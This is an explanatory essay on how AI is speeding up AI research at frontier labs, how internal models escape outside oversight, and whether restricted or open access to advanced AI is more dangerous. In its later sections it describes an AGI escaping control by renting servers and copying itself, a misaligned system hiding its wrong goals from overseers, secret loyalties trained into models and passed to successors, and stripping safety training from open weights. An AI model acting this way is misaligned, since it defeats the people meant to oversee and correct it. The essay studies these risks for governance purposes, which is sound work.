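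Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, or go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

Claude seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next, which is much of a researcher's job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

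The most detailed outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

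The main public evidence that AI is speeding up AI development is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and the same speed-up may not apply to messier work.

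Epoch AI's public scores show a similar change at Anthropic. The score of the company's best model rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then about 22 points a year until June 2026. However, Anthropic started the second period about 3 points behind OpenAI and ended it in the lead, so some of the acceleration was catching up.

The best models from all companies gained about 18 points a year between October 2025 and June 2026. No model then beat Fable 5's score through mid-August, and including those two months lowers the pace to 14 points a year, the same as the long-term trend. In October, Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 167, and that month's *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the models just below the top a score of 166. The industry's overall pace had therefore not clearly doubled by then, at least in models the public could use.

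In October, Google DeepMind also reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

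Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps Google finish and release models sooner, which it could do without making each year's improvement larger. Google's situation may also have changed in a month. Either way, the October report deserves more weight because it relied on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu made his remark in an interview. The evidence for a doubling is strongest for Anthropic.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

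AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

Models improve because companies find better methods and use more training compute. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress, or 0.5 units a year, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double from 1 unit a year to 2, methods would have to supply 1.5 units a year, which means improving three times as fast as before.

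Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress on methods grows with the square root of the work researchers do, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a speed-up in methods of two to three times, which would take four to nine times as much work.

Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which happens sooner when research is fast. Cotra therefore thinks researchers may need to be about ten times as fast by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, twelvefold, from internal models, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The answer would also change a lot if the assumed importance of compute were wrong.

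Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the period of faster progress is only a year old. Cotra's model includes two possible bottlenecks, the supply of compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

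### Whether rivals get the same help

A developer's lead over another company depends on how much more help it gets from AI. Rivals can use public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these models are quickly getting better at AI research.

Suppose a leader's private model makes its researchers ten times as fast, while a follower four months behind uses a public model that makes its researchers five times as fast. Under Cotra's assumptions, and ignoring that discoveries get harder to make, the leader progresses at about 2.1 times the old rate and the follower at about 1.6 times. If both had been gaining 14 points a year, the leader would gain 29 and the follower 23.

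After a year the gap has more than doubled, from 4.7 points to about 11, but the leader now moves so fast that the follower is still only 4.6 months behind. Measuring the lag in months would therefore barely show the change.

The example also shows why a private model may be a smaller advantage than it seems. The leader's researchers get twice as much help as the follower's, but the leader's overall progress is only about 29% faster. The follower could make up the difference by using more compute or copying methods the leader has already discovered.

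The leading companies all have private models, so each may be well ahead of the public without being far ahead of the others. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. If these companies speed up together, their customers and open-weight developers will fall behind.

Competition gives each company a reason to release models soon, and a shorter delay would offset the effect of faster progress on its private lead. If a company's progress doubles in speed, cutting its release delay from four months to two would keep the public 4.7 points behind. But this would leave less time for safety testing, and the company may want to keep the model for its own research.

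### What outsiders can see

A private model leaves outsiders little evidence to check. Customers don't report problems with it, independent researchers can't test it, and rivals can't compare it with their own. Stix and Pistillo expect companies to use some advanced systems only internally, possibly without ever releasing them.

Most safety testing also happens just before release, which is too late if the developer has been using the model for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that in the meantime someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue its own goals. METR recommends testing models before a company uses them widely, monitoring internal use, and telling the public about dangerous abilities even in models that are not for sale.

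The law covers internal use only partly. Kwon and Casper compared four American and European frameworks as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Treatment of internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those made solely for scientific research | Developers judge which changes are large enough to need a new assessment |
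| California's SB 53 | Requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires similar summaries, and developers must register | It has the same gaps and no protection for whistleblowers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Lets regulators act only when a company releases a system | A purely internal system would escape enforcement |

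The European exemption is narrow and would not cover a model that a company also sells. But a company might try to claim it for a model that does only AI research, which is the case where a private lead matters most.

Quarterly reports are also slow for systems that change every week. At 28 points a year, a model could gain 7 points between two reports. And regulators don't know what to ask for unless they know which systems exist. American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors inside power plants.

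AI companies have started to allow something similar. In early 2026 METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations the next month, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators track how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

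These evaluators can already correct what a company tells the public. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, which METR could read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

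The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

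But the companies still control what evaluators can publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. The removed parts included METR's reasons for estimating that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

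A developer will find it hard to prove that it has a private lead without putting that lead at risk. The best evidence is a description of the methods and results that created the lead, and a rival could use that description to catch up. The developer could share the full evidence confidentially with a government, but the public would then have to trust the government as well as the developer.

### A wait before the next model

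In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggested directly limiting how fast a private lead can compound by having a developer with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. His plan for legislation also included placing evaluators inside companies and giving the government power to block risky training.

Such a wait would set a company back by fewer days than the wait itself lasts. Suppose a company does research 1.5 times as fast as people alone with its old model, and twice as fast with its new one. In a 90-day wait, it does 135 days' worth of unaided work with the old model. With the new model, it would have done that work in 67.5 days, so it loses 22.5 days.

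The loss would be larger if the new model were a bigger improvement. If it made research four times as fast, the company could do the same 135 days of work in about 34 days, so it would lose about 56 days by waiting. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most.

The private lead would shrink only if outsiders got the model during the wait before it contributed to a successor. If the company released it on the first day, customers and rivals could use it for up to three months before then. Keeping it private would give testers time to study it but bring the public no closer to having it.

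Someone would have to define "much stronger". Otherwise, a company could build a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. Evaluators would also need to see which models researchers were using and for what. Staff could break the rule just by asking the new model for advice on an experiment, which would be much harder to detect from outside than a training run.

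## Whether restricted or open access is more dangerous

Opponents of open access mostly fear what a few murderous users would do with AGI, or what the AI would do once nobody could switch it off. Opponents of restriction are more afraid of the few people who would still have access.

### The case against open access

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks people have avoided one only through luck. For example, if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb, almost any physics student who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

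His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

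Motives matter because some people would do enormous harm even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose an AI system could help any user obtain a weapon that destroys a city. If everyone had the system without safeguards, all of these people could obtain the weapon. If only 10,000 people had the system, and they were as dangerous as people on average, the chance that the group included even one such person would be about 1%.

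Bostrom considers censorship a temporary measure at best, because other people can rediscover a secret. For some technologies, he would let people pay for the use of a machine without letting them buy the machine itself. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of anyone being able to buy a DNA synthesis machine. Structured access to AI works in much the same way, letting people use a system without having their own copy.

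If a black ball appeared and everyone already had the ingredients, Bostrom thinks civilisation might need constant surveillance to survive. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, at perhaps $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that a despot could use this to prevent rebellion, and he does not judge whether it would be worth the risk. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that people who look for new advantages of stronger government should also look for new disadvantages. Controlling a few AI systems would be much less intrusive than watching 8 billion people, which is a good reason to do it early if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

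In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre expects people to remove the safety training from any AGI whose weights are published or stolen, because somebody will want it to do what it refuses to do. Users soon made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models in this way after each release.

He thinks criminals, terrorists and rogue states would gain the most. The United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists, so an expert AI would help them less than it would help a group with no experts. This argument is more convincing for weapons than for cybersecurity, where many defenders, such as small hospitals, have no experts either.

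Aguirre worries even more about an AGI that obeys nobody. It could earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself. He compares it to invasive species such as the cane toad, which are very hard to remove once they spread. People might also lose control without any attack, if AGIs gradually took over so much work and so many decisions that no human institution could reverse the change.

An escaped AGI would still need chips. If it ran on 1% of the world's supply while equally capable, obedient systems ran on the rest, it would be badly outnumbered, at least at first. But closed weights don't guarantee containment. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Aguirre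 concludes that nobody should build AGI until people can definitely keep it under control, and that the public should take part in the decision.

### Evidence from a laboratory and from real attacks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps amateurs with hands-on, potentially dangerous biology. From June to August 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

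This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6% did, and with so few successes the trial could easily miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate to about 12%, the trial would have had roughly a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

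The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. AI seems to help much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

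An AGI would presumably make fewer mistakes than the models of 2025, and it might run laboratory machines itself, so a user's lack of practical skill would matter less. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn most amateurs into bioweapon makers in 2025, but it provides little evidence about AGI.

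Criminals already use AI to hack real targets. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers combine legitimate security-testing software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Keeping all weights closed would therefore have blocked only the first of these sources.

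The attacks were fast, thorough and cheap, but they exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to notice. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, but many organisations don't follow it. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, had warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

The reassuring part of this finding may not last. A week later the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Open models have clearly helped criminals, but nobody has yet shown that they have caused the kind of catastrophe Bostrom and Aguirre fear.

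### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

The worst case for restricted access is that someone who has it uses advanced AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could do this.

People who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and either can refuse. A coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove the need for such cooperation.

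Suppose a company's AI does most of its research and the company gets far ahead of its rivals. Its chief executive, or a president who controls the company, has the equivalent of millions of expert workers that nobody else has. These workers can plan strategy, break into military computers and design weapons, while opponents have only human advisers or weaker models.

The leader can also make these workers loyal. He could openly order the AI systems that replace officials and soldiers to obey him. Or someone at the developer could train a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Once the army and civil service depended on such systems, the leader would need very few people to cooperate. He could carry out a military coup, gradually dismantle courts and elections, or build a private force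 strong enough to defeat the state.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If it needs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 13%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 95%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how people influence one another, but the difference would be large under most assumptions.

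The argument that restricted access could enable a coup assumes AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, which probably means robots that can control streets and buildings. It also assumes that one group gets far ahead, but in late 2026 several companies had models of about the same quality. The protection this competition provides would disappear if the companies merged or one government took control of them all. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, but anyone who controls the weights can remove the refusal, as Llama's users did, and an insider has no filter or account ban to get around.

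Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against helping anyone seize power, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several independent institutions. A parliament with a system as good as the president's, for example, would have a better chance of noticing if he tried to seize power. Davidson and colleagues don't conclude that companies should publish their weights.

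### Training AGI in secret

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks secrecy would make both accidents and coups more likely. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a new ability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to extend the delay, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a government order to stop.

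A few dozen people would then have to judge whether they could trust systems more capable than themselves. They could correct many faults, but a system with the wrong goals might prevent them from noticing that its goals were wrong. Kokotajlo thinks a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. The people in charge would also be in a hurry, would want to believe they hadn't taken huge risks, and would hesitate to consult outsiders who might leak.

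Secrecy would also be unfair, because the same small group would decide questions that affect everyone. For example, they might have to decide whether the AI should side with the company or the government if the two came into conflict.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity. Like Bostrom in 2017, he worried that it would produce a close race, which somebody might win by neglecting safety. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about an American project even if the American public does not, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was kept secret from Congress.

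He also decided that he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had hoped that good people would get AGI first, but now thinks that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

His compromise is to tell everyone what the best systems can do and let outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights from terrorists. Once its models scored above certain thresholds on tests, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would explain why it thought those systems were safe and let its staff criticise the explanation in public. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it admitted six METR staff in October 2026.

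Some of the 10,000 accounts would be stolen or misused. If thieves stole one in a thousand each year, that would be ten accounts, and rivals could also use some accounts to distil the model. But a developer can close a stolen account. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the cost of disclosure because China will probably know anyway. That is less reassuring about criminals, who don't have a state's intelligence services. He is not confident in the details of his proposals. But publishing test results and safety arguments would not let anyone run the model, so the case for it is much stronger than the case for publishing weights.

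### Who should decide

If some people get more access than others, someone has to choose them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects to leaving that choice to companies. When Anthropic secretly weakened its model's answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems, he thinks the main problem was that the company assumed it had the right to decide this. He describes many leaders of AI companies as thoughtful, but argues that their good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

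His alternative is a research commons, in which universities, companies and public bodies would pool enough computing power, money and staff to work on the most advanced AI in the open. This would give scientists somewhere else to work, though he accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would also have to decide what was too dangerous to publish.

| | Companies | Governments | An independent body |
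|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Broad ones for some programmes | The US review framework was still secret in September 2026 | A law could require them |
| Appeal | Usually to the same company | To the courts, which often defer on national security | Possibly to a separate panel |
| Conflicts of interest | Applicants may be competitors or critics | Governments want the systems for their own armies and spies | It may depend on companies for money, staff or information |
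| Treatment of foreigners | Companies often want foreign customers | Governments usually put their own citizens first | Depends on who sets it up |

A filter on questions about toxicity might block a pharmacologist at a small university. A company might refuse her access because it doubts her laboratory is secure, or because her drug would compete with a partner's, and she may never find out which. A government might not tell her the criteria. If she were foreign, it might exclude her regardless of her purpose, as the American government did to foreign users in June 2026. An independent body could give her written reasons and a second hearing, but it would know less about the model than the developer and might take months to answer.

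Some rules would make decisions about access fairer, whoever makes them. Applicants should know what they have to prove and when they will get an answer. Refusals should come with reasons, and appeals should go to someone who did not make the first decision. Nobody should lose access for competing with the developer or criticising it. Foreigners should face the same test as citizens unless there is a specific reason to treat them differently.

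Published criteria would help attackers write convincing applications, so the decision-maker would have to keep its fraud-detection methods secret. It would also need the power to suspend access in an emergency before explaining why. Such a suspension should lapse unless a senior official renews it, as American limits on satellite images now do.

It would probably be safest to divide control over access among companies, an independent panel and governments, because each has different conflicts of interest. Companies could check applicants, the panel could hear appeals, and governments could suspend access for a limited time.

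### Wide use with closed weights

A developer could also let nearly everyone use its best model while keeping its weights private, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. This reduces the dangers of both restricted and open access but doesn't eliminate them.

Suppose a billion people use such a model and 1,000 of them want to build a weapon. If each tries ten times and a filter stops 99% of attempts, about 100 get through. If the developer bans people after their first blocked request, and they can't open new accounts, only about ten get through. With an open model and no filter, all 1,000 people would get their answers, though they would still be far from having a weapon, as the novices in Massachusetts found.

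To enforce such bans, the developer has to know who its billion users are and examine what they ask. This is a mild version of the surveillance that Bostrom describes. The developer, or a government that could compel it to share its records, would learn a great deal about people's plans, including plans to oppose that government.

Wide use also makes a coup harder, because a would-be dictator's opponents would have a strong model too. But he might be able to cut off their access, and the developer's staff would probably have a newer model with fewer safeguards. A model secretly loyal to one person would be especially dangerous if everyone used it, because that person could then influence the army, the courts and the newspapers. Open weights would let more people search for such a loyalty, though with current methods they might well miss it.

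Open models a few months behind the best one would give people a fallback if they lost access to it. They would also give attackers the same abilities a few months later.

A developer can publish closed weights later, but cannot recall them once they are published. This is a good reason to keep the weights of a new and possibly dangerous system closed at first, as long as courts, voters or rivals can still force the developer to share access. If a leader had already used AGI to remove all opposition, nobody could force them to share it, so restriction could also become permanent.
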